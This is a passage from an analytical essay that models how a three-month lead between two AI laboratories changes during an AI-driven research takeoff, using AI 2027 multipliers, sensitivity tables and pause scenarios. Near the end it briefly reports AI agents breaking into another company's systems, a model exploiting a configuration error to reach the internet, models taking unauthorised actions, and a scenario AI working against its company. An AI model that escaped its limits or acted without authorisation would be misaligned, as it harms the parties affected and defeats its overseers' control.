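Finally, suppose the follower works at 80% of the leader's pace at every level but still gets its superhuman coder in month 3, three months after the leader. When the leader reaches artificial superintelligence, the calendar lead has grown to 5.6 months, and the follower's multiplier is 34, about half of what it would have been at equal pace. The progress gap is about 111 human-only years, only slightly more than the baseline's 106.

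## How the gap changes with each speedup multiplier

The multipliers in the worked example (5, 25, 250 and 2,000) are guesses informed by small surveys. Other plausible values lengthen the takeoff from ten months to two years or shorten it to less than four months. In the cases below, the two laboratories are again identical and isolated, and the follower is three months behind. The figures are illustrative and use the same formula as before.

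### Changing all four multipliers together

If all four multipliers are halved, the leader moves through the same levels at half the speed, and the takeoff lasts 20.5 months instead of 10.3. The three-month lead is then the same share of the takeoff as a month and a half was in the baseline. When the leader reaches artificial superintelligence, the follower already has a superintelligent AI researcher. The follower's multiplier is 155 and the leader's is 1,000, and the progress gap is about 85 human-only years instead of 106.

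Doubling all four speedup multipliers cuts the takeoff to 5.1 months. When the leader finishes, the follower has only a superhuman coder, and its multiplier is 35 against the leader's 4,000. The gap is then 115 years of research at the human-only pace.

Multiplying every speedup multiplier by any factor c has exactly the same effect on the final gap as multiplying the calendar lead by c. Someone who overestimates all the multipliers twofold will therefore misjudge the final gap as badly as someone who mistakes a three-month lead for a six-month one.

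As with the longer leads in the worked example, the final gap understates how much these cases differ. The leader ends up about 6 times as fast as the follower with halved multipliers, 30 times as fast in the baseline and 115 times as fast with doubled multipliers.

### Changing one multiplier at a time

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each multiplier separately. In the baseline, the takeoff lasts 10.3 months and the final gap is 106 human-only years.

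| Multiplier changed | Takeoff if halved | Takeoff if doubled | Final gap if halved | Final gap if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20.5 months | 5.1 months | 85 | 115 |
| Superhuman coder (5) | 13.0 months | 8.6 months | 106 | 106 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (25) | 14.0 months | 7.9 months | 105 | 108 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (250) | 12.4 months | 8.9 months | 94 | 111 |
| Artificial superintelligence (2,000) | 10.8 months | 9.9 months | 102 | 108 |

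The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier has the largest effect on the length of the takeoff. It sets the speed at the end of the first stage and at the start of the second, and those two stages take 8.3 of the 10.3 months.

The last multiplier has the smallest effect on the length of the takeoff because it applies only at the end of the shortest stage. The leader spends 57% of that stage with a multiplier below 500, so the stage's length depends mostly on the leader's starting speed. Even an infinitely high final multiplier could not bring the takeoff below 8.3 months. If the multiplier instead stopped rising at 250, the takeoff would still take only 12.9 months. The final gap would change much more, falling to 62.5 human-only years, because the leader would no longer make such rapid progress in the last weeks.

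The superhuman coder's multiplier changes the length of the takeoff but not the final gap, which is the progress the leader made in its last three months. By then, the leader was already past the first stage. The multiplier does affect the gap earlier in the takeoff. When the leader reaches the superhuman AI researcher, the gap is 2.7 human-only years if the coder's multiplier was 2.5, and 3.9 if it was 10.

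### A wider range for the superhuman AI researcher

Halving or doubling a multiplier is a small change compared with the published uncertainty. One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher has a 90% interval from 8 to 139. With the other three multipliers kept at their baseline values, takeoff lasts 17.6 months at a multiplier of 8 and 5.9 months at 139. The final gap barely changes, from 104 human-only years at 8 to 112 at 139.

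However, leaving the other multipliers unchanged is odd, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the later ones from the superhuman AI researcher's 25. They asked researchers how much faster a company would advance if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Counting only research taste, the median answer was 3.25 times. The superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such steps above the superhuman one, and 3.25² is roughly 10, so its multiplier is 10 × 25 = 250. They multiplied that by another 8 to get 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. If the 25 is wrong, the 250 and the 2,000 are probably wrong in the same direction.

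Keeping those ratios makes the results much more extreme:

| Multipliers | Takeoff | Follower's latest milestone at the end | Follower's multiplier / leader's multiplier | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 80, 640 | 24.8 months | superintelligent AI researcher | 142 / 640 | 69 |
| 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 10.3 months | superhuman AI researcher | 67 / 2,000 | 106 |
| 5, 139, 1,390, 11,120 | 3.8 months | superhuman coder | 6.8 / 11,120 | just under 118 |

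The first and last rows both start from a three-month lead and use multipliers that are possible under the forecast. In the first row, the follower is a serious competitor whose AI does research about a fifth as fast as the leader's. In the last row, the follower has barely begun its takeoff.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that almost instant coding by a superhuman coder would help a laboratory with fixed computing power. The most important is what they call flexible prioritization. A company normally splits its chips among many teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might therefore make its project only 1.5 times as fast. If the code were ready almost at once, the same change could make the project about five times as fast.

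They estimated that this would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments would multiply that by 1.2 to 2, wasting less compute by another 1.2 to 2, and running more sophisticated experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. A workforce of near-identical copies might share the same blind spots, so they also multiplied by 0.8 to 1. Together the factors give 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5. Within that interval, the baseline takeoff lasts between 8.6 and 11.6 months.

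For the superhuman AI researcher they tried three methods, with very different results.

Listing the speedups again gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high. It is also higher than the 250 they assign to the next milestone, so it cannot simply replace the 25 in the baseline.

**Building up from surveys** gave 26, with the interval of 8 to 139 used above. Kokotajlo and Lifland began by imagining that every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, and so had a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies probably depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty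 times 22% is about 7, which they multiplied by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then reduced the result for lack of diversity.

An estimate based on a more direct survey put the multiplier at 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would advance if their company had thirty copies of each employee, all working thirty times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and centred on about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered overall progress and they needed software progress alone. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for quality.

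Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two survey-based estimates agreed so closely, and chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would advance 6.25 times as fast as one made up of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of that gain on a log scale, which gives 2.5, the square root of 6.25. They put the factor between 1.25 and 5. Using 1.25 would halve both estimates and using 5 would double both, so the two would still agree.

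The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters just as much. At 60%, the same extrapolation gives a speedup of about 14 instead of 7, and a final estimate of about 52.

The five employees' answers also show that multiplying separate speedups is unreliable. They had estimated several speedups individually, such as the gain from catching bugs before an experiment runs. Multiplying those estimates gave results centred on 14, almost three times their direct answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the 417 partly for a similar reason, but the estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder uses the same method. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to suspect that this 5 is too high.

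Estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch imply much lower multipliers. They thought humans would need 11.5 years to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, less than the forecast's 19, but they expected the step to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Dividing one median by the other gives an average speedup of about 12, compared with 64 in the baseline. This is a rough comparison of medians from only three people, but it suggests that they disagreed with the forecast mainly about the multipliers.

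### The argument from bottlenecks

One common objection to such high multipliers is Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up part of a process. If a task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, then research can never become more than ten times as fast. The general formula is

speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how much faster that part becomes. By this formula, making coding 100 times as fast would speed up research fivefold only if coding took up 81% of the time.

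Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the formula assumes the laboratory keeps doing the same work. Suppose an AI can't help run experiments, which take up half of researchers' time, but is very good at choosing them. If each experiment teaches the laboratory five times as much, research can be much more than twice as fast. This is a good answer for the superhuman AI researcher and its successors, which choose the experiments themselves. It is less convincing for the superhuman coder, because humans still make those choices. At that stage, the forecast relies on the laboratory rearranging its compute around nearly free code, and the forecasters can only guess how much that would achieve.

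Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, discusses a related objection about compute in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten). The scenario forecasts fast progress even with a fixed supply of chips because researchers can find better algorithms. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to test those algorithms. Smarter researchers might get more out of each test, but in that case AI will not speed up research much until it is already smarter than human researchers.

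In this form, the objection applies mainly to the superhuman coder. If its multiplier were only 1.5 and the others stayed the same, the takeoff would last about 16 months. The follower would have more time to catch up by copying or to respond politically, but the final gap would still be 106 human-only years.

The objection is far more damaging if the bottleneck never goes away. If the multiplier starts at 5 and can never exceed 10, the takeoff lasts about 12 years. At the end, both laboratories have a multiplier of 10, and the three-month lead is worth 2.5 human-only years. The race therefore depends much more on whether better AI can keep getting more out of each experiment than on the exact value of any one multiplier.

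Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need a lot of compute, and say that their estimates allow for it. They think talent matters greatly even with fixed compute, and cite the 6.25 from their survey and the very high pay of top researchers. They also cite a Twitter poll with 185 answers, in which most people thought that ten times as much compute would at most double the speed of their own research. None of this evidence is strong. The poll's respondents probably use less compute than researchers at the leading companies, and everybody who answered the surveys was imagining a situation that no laboratory has been in.

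Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, think the need for experiments and data would end a software-driven takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. Their argument is mostly about diminishing returns, which could stop a takeoff no matter how high the multipliers were.

Some critics also ask why the multiplier should not level off below 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it must level off somewhere, and say the story would be basically the same if it leveled off at 1,000. The table supports them on the length of the takeoff, since a final multiplier of 1,000 adds only about two weeks.

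They expect a higher ceiling because a few researchers are far better than the rest and there is no sign that the best are near a limit. From this spread among humans, they guess that a vastly larger population would include someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best, though they call this highly speculative.

### What the newer model changed

The largest revision came from criticism of how the April 2025 model handled the years before the superhuman coder. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal had found real problems in that part of the model. He accepted some of titotal's points about the forecast, but not the argument that such modelling has little value.

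In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the superhuman coder arrives about five years later than in the most similar version of the old model. The organisation attributes about two of those years to AI helping less before that milestone. This is partly because of the mistake about diminishing returns that Lifland described on AXRP, and partly because the old model overestimated how useful early AIs would be.

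In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder was also halfway to the superhuman coder's speedup multiplier on a logarithmic scale. If the multiplier starts at 1 and ends at 5, an AI halfway there would make research √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model gives much lower multipliers for AIs partway there. A programming error accounted for about half of the difference, and an overly optimistic interpolation accounted for the rest.

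Counting the compute available for experiments as an input to software progress accounts for another year of the delay. The old model left this input out for this period, so including it moved the modellers partway towards the sceptics' view. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did revised estimates of other inputs.

The new model also treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model, because the lab would still have a fixed amount of compute and no better ideas about how to use it. Better research taste gets more out of every experiment, so it does not hit that limit. Any very fast takeoff in the model therefore comes mostly from improvements in AI's research taste. Lifland said hardly anyone has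 publicly studied how quickly this skill improves.

These changes affect the date of the takeoff much more than the size of the final gap. Suppose the leader's multiplier averages 1.5 instead of about 5 in the three months before its superhuman coder. The gap at the start of the takeoff is then 0.375 human-only years instead of about 1.25. If everything after that stays the same, the final gap is still 106.

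*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the forecasts back towards earlier dates in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks would need to be for full automation, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The reasons listed in the update concern progress in coding and do not include a new measurement of how much AI speeds up research.

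Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would much rather extrapolate such measurements if they existed. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), takes a step in that direction by using estimates of the speedup, along with AI companies' revenue, to help predict full coding automation. It uses the multiplier minus 1, which is the extra progress due to AI. In the model, this extra progress doubles at a roughly steady rate long before full automation, and later doublings take less time.

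If the extra progress, meaning the part of the multiplier above 1, kept doubling, a multiplier of 1.4 would become 1.8 after one doubling, 2.6 after two and 4.2 after three. This growth is easy to underestimate because the multiplier itself rises slowly at first.

The AI Futures Project titled its next update, dated 10 November 2026, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. That would bring its forecast back close to the original date.

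### Measured speedups

Measured speedups are much lower than 5, and most come from asking people how much AI helps them. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reported a speedup of 20 to 40% among Anthropic's employees, based on the document that accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI was probably already writing most of the company's code then, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the multiplier.

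Even the 20 to 40% is probably too high an estimate of the multiplier, because it covers only the employees' own work. Experiments take just as long to run when the people who designed them work faster. By Amdahl's law, if engineering makes up half of the research process, doubling its speed makes the whole process only 1.33 times as fast.

Self-reports can also be wrong. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity. But it cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

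To measure how much AI speeds people up, researchers have to compare work done with and without it, and these controlled comparisons are becoming harder to make. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, told Lifland that METR was still trying but could no longer really do this because nobody wants to give up AI. The people who benefit most may be the least willing to work without it, so a study of those who agree could underestimate the speedup.

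The blog Second Thoughts used the AI 2027 team's own scoring to argue that the scenario had been much too optimistic about research speedups. By that scoring, the speedup from AI was 17% of what the team had predicted. The overall score was higher, at 65%, mostly because of measures such as benchmark results and data centre construction. In a reply, a member of the team said that the leading laboratories' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the AI useful, which makes a large research speedup in the laboratories more plausible but does not measure it.

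Redwood expected large speedups to come late. It compressed the AI 2027 timeline to show what Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 would require. On that timeline, research engineers would have to work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. Redwood put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%, and thought engineering was more likely to be around twice as fast by early 2027. It argued that AI can make engineers considerably faster before it greatly changes the overall pace of AI progress.

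### What three months are worth below a multiplier of 2

At these lower speeds, the lead in calendar months is still close to the lead in months of human research time. The table assumes that the leader's multiplier has been constant for the last three months.

| Leader's multiplier | Progress gap from a three-month lead | The same gap in months of human research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 human-only years | 3 |
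| 1.2 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 15 |

With a multiplier of 1.4, AI adds only about five weeks of human research to a three-month lead. A few good hires or a failed training run could change the lead by more than that.

A leader whose AI was clearly better would gain more, but slowly. If two laboratories start level and one has a multiplier of 2 for a year while the other stays at 1.4, the gap grows to 0.6 human-only years. The slower laboratory could cover that in about five months at its current speed. But in the baseline takeoff, the leader's multiplier is close to 2,000 just before artificial superintelligence, so it makes its last 0.6 human-only years of progress in under three hours.

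## How the lead changes with the date of each milestone

The multipliers set how fast a laboratory gets through a stage. The human-only times set how much work the stage contains, and they are much more uncertain. If both laboratories need more work than expected, the follower is still three months behind afterwards, but if only one does, the lead grows or shrinks by the whole delay. The cases below use the stage-time formula from the worked example, and the results are again illustrative.

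### When both laboratories need longer

The next table keeps the baseline multipliers and runs each stage with the ends of its published 80% interval.

| Stage | Human-only time (low / median / high) | Stage time (low / median / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 1.5 / 4 / 10 years | 1.8 / 4.8 / 11.9 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 2.3 / 19 / 380 years | 13 days / 3.6 months / 5.9 years |
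| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 2.4 / 95 / 1,000,000 years | 1.5 days / 1.9 months / about 1,700 years |

For the second stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a simulated range of 0.04 to 56 years. The lower end matches the table, but the 56 is probably a mistake, perhaps for 5.6. If one simulation in ten spent 56 years or more on this stage, their interval for the date of the superintelligent AI researcher would have to extend into the 2080s, but it ends in 2034.

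Varying only the second stage's human-only time gives takeoffs lasting from 7.1 months to 6.5 years, a factor of 11. The widest range of multipliers in the previous section gave 3.8 to 24.8 months, a factor of 6.5. The difference would be larger if both ranges used the same interval, because the multipliers' range was a 90% interval and this one is an 80% interval. Most of the extra spread is toward longer takeoffs. A very easy second stage saves only about three months, since the other two stages take as long as before.

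The last two stages would probably both be easy or both be hard, because Kokotajlo and Lifland derive both from one guess, that it would take 5 human-only years to get from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to the superhuman AI researcher. Their 80% interval for that guess is 1 to 25 years. With 1 year, their formula gives 11 × 1.1² − 11 = 2.3 human-only years for the second stage, and with 25 years it gives 35 × 3.5² − 35 = 394, close to the ends of their published interval for that stage.

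The next table works through the race with both stages, keeping the first at four human-only years. The follower is three months behind, and the last two columns show the situation when the leader reaches artificial superintelligence.

| Guess | Human-only time for the last two stages | Takeoff | Follower's multiplier / leader's multiplier | Progress gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 and 4.4 years | 5.3 months | 8 / 2,000 | 9.5 human-only years |
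| Baseline | 19 and 95 years | 10.3 months | 67 / 2,000 | 106 human-only years |
| 25 years | 394 and about 18,000 years | about 37 years | 1,890 / 2,000 | about 490 human-only years |

The progress gap is about fifty times as large in the last row as in the first, yet the follower in the last row is nearly level with the leader. This is because the gap of 490 human-only years is a small fraction of the 18,000 that superintelligence takes in that row. In the first row, only about 11 human-only years of work separate a superhuman coder from a superintelligence, so a gap of 9.5 is most of that distance. To judge a gap in human-only years, we therefore need to know how many such years separate the milestones.

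The professional forecasters from FutureSearch whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted gave much less weight to a slow second stage. Their interval for that stage was 1.75 to 27 human-only years, which the baseline multipliers shorten to between ten days and five months.

The date of the first milestone matters less for the race than its prominence in public debate suggests, because changing it moves the start of the takeoff for both laboratories. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave median dates for the superhuman coder of 2030 and 2028 respectively, and FutureSearch's forecasters gave 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that an error in their code had shifted the model's median by about nine months, three times the lead in the worked example. A shift of nine months, or even five years, changes the outcome only indirectly, for instance because the gap between the laboratories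 may have changed by then.

### When one laboratory gets lucky

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. If this is true of the leader's coder but not the follower's, and the two laboratories are otherwise equal, the leader skips the first stage and gains 4.8 months, so its lead grows from 3 months to 7.8. The leader reaches artificial superintelligence 5.5 months after its superhuman coder, when the follower still has only a superhuman coder and a multiplier of about 9.

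If the follower is lucky and the leader is not, the follower gets a superhuman AI researcher in month 3. The leader gets one in month 4.8, so the follower ends up almost two months ahead.

If the two laboratories' luck were independent, each of these outcomes would have a probability of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%. The true figures are probably lower. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 15% because nobody can predict which skills will be hard for AI, and because skill at coding may carry over to the rest of research. These reasons are mostly about the technology, so if they hold for one laboratory's AI, they are likely to hold for the other's.

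For a smaller difference, suppose one laboratory lacks only the right training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years, while the other's AI has a flaw that would take human scientists alone five years to fix. The first stage then takes them 2.4 and 6.0 calendar months respectively. The leader extends its lead to 6.6 months if it has the easier problem, but finishes about two and a half weeks after the follower if it has the harder one.

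How much unexpected work would erase the leader's three-month lead depends on the stage in which it arises. In the first stage, the lead disappears if the leader needs 2.5 more years of human-only work than the follower. The figure rises to 16 years in the second stage and about 149 in the last, because the AI does the extra work so quickly. The extra work equals 63% of the planned work in the first stage and 156% in the last. The published intervals are wide enough to allow surprises of this size, but a surprise changes the order only if the follower doesn't face the same extra work.

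### A follower with less computing power

A shortage of chips delays a lab at every stage. In AI 2027, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute while OpenBrain has 20%.

Suppose a follower gets its superhuman coder three months after the leader, and from then on does research at half the pace the leader had at the same level of capability. The follower takes twice as long to complete each stage, so it falls further behind by the number of months the leader spent on that stage. The leader reaches the later milestones 4.8, 8.3 and 10.3 months after getting its superhuman coder, so its lead grows to 7.8, 11.3 and 13.3 months. The table includes other values of the relative research pace, k.

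| Relative pace (k) | Lead at superhuman coder | Lead at superhuman AI researcher | Lead at superintelligent AI researcher | Lead at artificial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 4.2 months | 5.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 7.8 months | 11.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 17.3 months | 28.0 months | 33.8 months |

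If the laggard moves at half the leader's pace, the lead grows by the length of the takeoff, so a short takeoff limits the growth. If all multipliers doubled and the takeoff took 5.1 months, the lead would end at 8.1 months. If the takeoff took two years, the lead would end at 27 months.

A long takeoff still helps a follower working at half the leader's pace much less than it helps an equal one. In a ten-year takeoff, an identical laboratory three months behind has about half the leader's multiplier when the leader finishes. A laboratory working at half pace can cover at most half of the leader's timetable by then, however long the timetable is, and the first stage alone takes up 47% of it. So if the stages keep their proportions, the slower follower has at best only just passed the superhuman AI researcher milestone when the leader reaches superintelligence, unless it can copy or steal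 what it lacks. In the baseline it has not reached that milestone, and the progress gap is about 116 human-only years.

Half the compute probably does not mean half the pace, though. The scenario compares the two laboratories on the same date, when DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace but its AI is also two months behind. By the baseline formula, an otherwise identical laboratory two months behind would be working at only 37% of OpenBrain's pace on that date, even with just as many chips. We therefore cannot work out from the scenario's figure how much of the difference comes from compute.

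Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed from their surveys that researchers at leading companies would work at 40% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. If each halving of compute slows them by the same factor, half the compute would leave them at about 76% of full speed. The three-month lead would then grow to 6.3 months instead of 13.3. A laboratory would have to lose more than four fifths of its chips to slow to half speed.

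The surveys, however, asked about human researchers. Once AI does the research, compute also determines how many researchers a laboratory can run, and experiments are more likely to limit its progress. In a discussion of secret data centres, AI 2027 treats research speed as roughly proportional to compute, so a hidden cluster with 5% of the chips previously available does research about 5% as fast. On that assumption, half the compute does mean half the pace of research.

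For now, other advantages may outweigh chips. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies and picks Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, even though it places Anthropic last in both compute and data. Google has the best average ranking, but the forecaster gave more weight to talent and to the automation of research, where Anthropic came first. The forecast is one person's judgement, not a measurement of research pace, and it covers a period in which people still direct the research. In AI 2027, brilliant researchers can make up for a shortage of chips only until AIs do all the research on both sides.

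### What a pause costs

If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for three months while the follower continues, the follower catches up on the day the pause ends. A pause as long as the calendar lead eliminates the lead, whether the multiplier is 1 or 1,000.

A leader that pauses for three months loses three months to its rival at any of the milestones, because it can do the same research just as fast after the pause. The amount of research it forgoes during the pause does depend on the multiplier. If it stops on finishing its superhuman coder, it forgoes 1.7 human-only years of progress. The figure rises to 11.7 years at the superhuman AI researcher and more than 95 at the superintelligent AI researcher.

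Even a short pause by the leader can change how the race ends. A one-month pause reduces a three-month lead to two months, which raises the follower's multiplier when the leader reaches artificial superintelligence from 67 to 207.

A leader with more compute can pause for longer without losing its lead. If the follower moves at half the leader's pace, the leader could pause for 7.8 months after reaching the superhuman AI researcher milestone before the follower caught up. It could instead pause for half of the time throughout the takeoff and keep its lead at three months. In general, a leader can pause for a share 1 − k of the time without its lead in months shrinking.

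Slowing down shortens a lead less than stopping for the same period. A leader that works at 80% of its normal pace for five months loses one month. The same calculation applies to safety measures that run all the time, such as the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. As an upper limit, if monitoring covered all research computation and pace were proportional to compute, the takeoff would take 20% longer, and a leader whose rival did no monitoring would lose about two of its three months. With the weaker effect of compute implied by the surveys, it would lose a little over three weeks.

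In an alternative ending to AI 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 in October 2027 to slow OpenBrain down, because the company's best AI may be working against it. DeepCent is two months behind at the time. OpenBrain shuts that AI down and replaces it with a more transparent one, and the multiplier falls from 70 to about 20. By December, the two companies have AIs of similar ability.

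Switching back to a weaker AI sets the leader back more than pausing would, because the leader also has to regain its old level. Under the baseline formula, getting from a multiplier of 20 to one of 70 takes 2.8 months, which is longer than the two-month lead. An identical follower two months behind would have had a multiplier of about 29 on the day of the switch, so it would have moved ahead immediately. OpenBrain might recover faster than that formula implies, since it keeps the knowledge it gained from the stronger AI.

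The US government rescues OpenBrain's position by making its American rivals sell it most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Three months later, in February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. In the baseline, going from 150 to 200 takes only five days. If pace were proportional to compute, DeepCent would be much further behind, especially since American cyberattacks are slowing it as well. Either extra chips help much less than that in the scenario, or OpenBrain is using much of its capacity for safety.

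The scenario's writers do not recommend this ending as a plan, although they think slowing down is the better of the two choices.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

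Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pauses affected only some training environments. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

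OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If all its research had stopped on those days and no rival had paused, it would have lost 25 days of lead, or a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. Some work continued, so the pauses themselves probably reduced its lead by less, but its largest run was on hold for more than two weeks. OpenAI acknowledged delays to its frontier research without saying how long they were or whether a competitor had gained on it. Anthropic also paused that summer, which may have offset some of OpenAI's loss relative to Anthropic, but not relative to laboratories that kept training.

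This arithmetic is one reason companies hesitate to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition whose signatories, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, say that competition prevents any single laboratory from slowing down. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It now favours a verifiable slowdown across the whole industry.

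A joint pause would spare the leader this loss, but its effect would depend on its terms. If the follower is three months behind and both laboratories stop on the same day for six months, the progress gap stays the same, but the follower takes nine months instead of three to reach the level at which the leader paused. If each laboratory must instead stop for six months when it reaches a certain capability, the follower catches up halfway through the leader's pause, and the two have equal AIs for three months. The leader resumes first and is three months ahead again. A follower afraid of what the leader might do with its advantage would presumably prefer the second rule.

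## Diminishing returns and limits to software progress

A pause shortens a lead by some number of months, and those months matter more if research keeps speeding up. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, but finding it uses up the easy ideas. If the work gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows, progress slows, and a three-month lead becomes a smaller and smaller advantage.

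### The returns parameter

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. It starts with one AI writing one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings instead need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress stays steady if each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last.

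The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle case and 1.7 in the explosion case.

To see how r sets the pace, let A be software efficiency and E the cumulative research effort.

1. By the definition of r, A is proportional to E^r, so E is proportional to A^(1/r).
2. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A.
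3. E therefore grows at a proportional rate of A / A^(1/r), times a constant. A grows r times as fast as E, so it follows the same law:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

With r = 1, the exponent is zero, so efficiency keeps doubling at the same pace. With r = 2, the growth rate doubles each time efficiency quadruples. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two, using the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that AI can speed up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

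Progress can also be fast for a while without accelerating. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, Forethought calculates that efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With the same first doubling and r = 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

### The ratio between two identical laboratories

Suppose the follower is three months behind an otherwise identical leader, whose efficiency starts at 1 and initially doubles every three months. The follower repeats the leader's path, so the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's is the factor by which the leader has improved in the last three months. These figures are illustrative.

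| r | Ratio when the leader's efficiency is 1 | Ratio at 16 | Ratio at 256 | Time the leader takes from 1 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 1.003 | 92 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 43 | 8 months |
| 4 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 111 | 6 months |

The calendar lead is three months throughout the table. The starting ratios differ because each law also applies to the three months before the start. In the top row, the two laboratories end up with practically the same AI, although the follower is still three months behind.

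The table assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research. But they would duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this with a second parameter, p, which it estimates at about 0.3. Doubling the workforce then makes research only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast, and the exponent in the growth law becomes p × (1 − 1/r).

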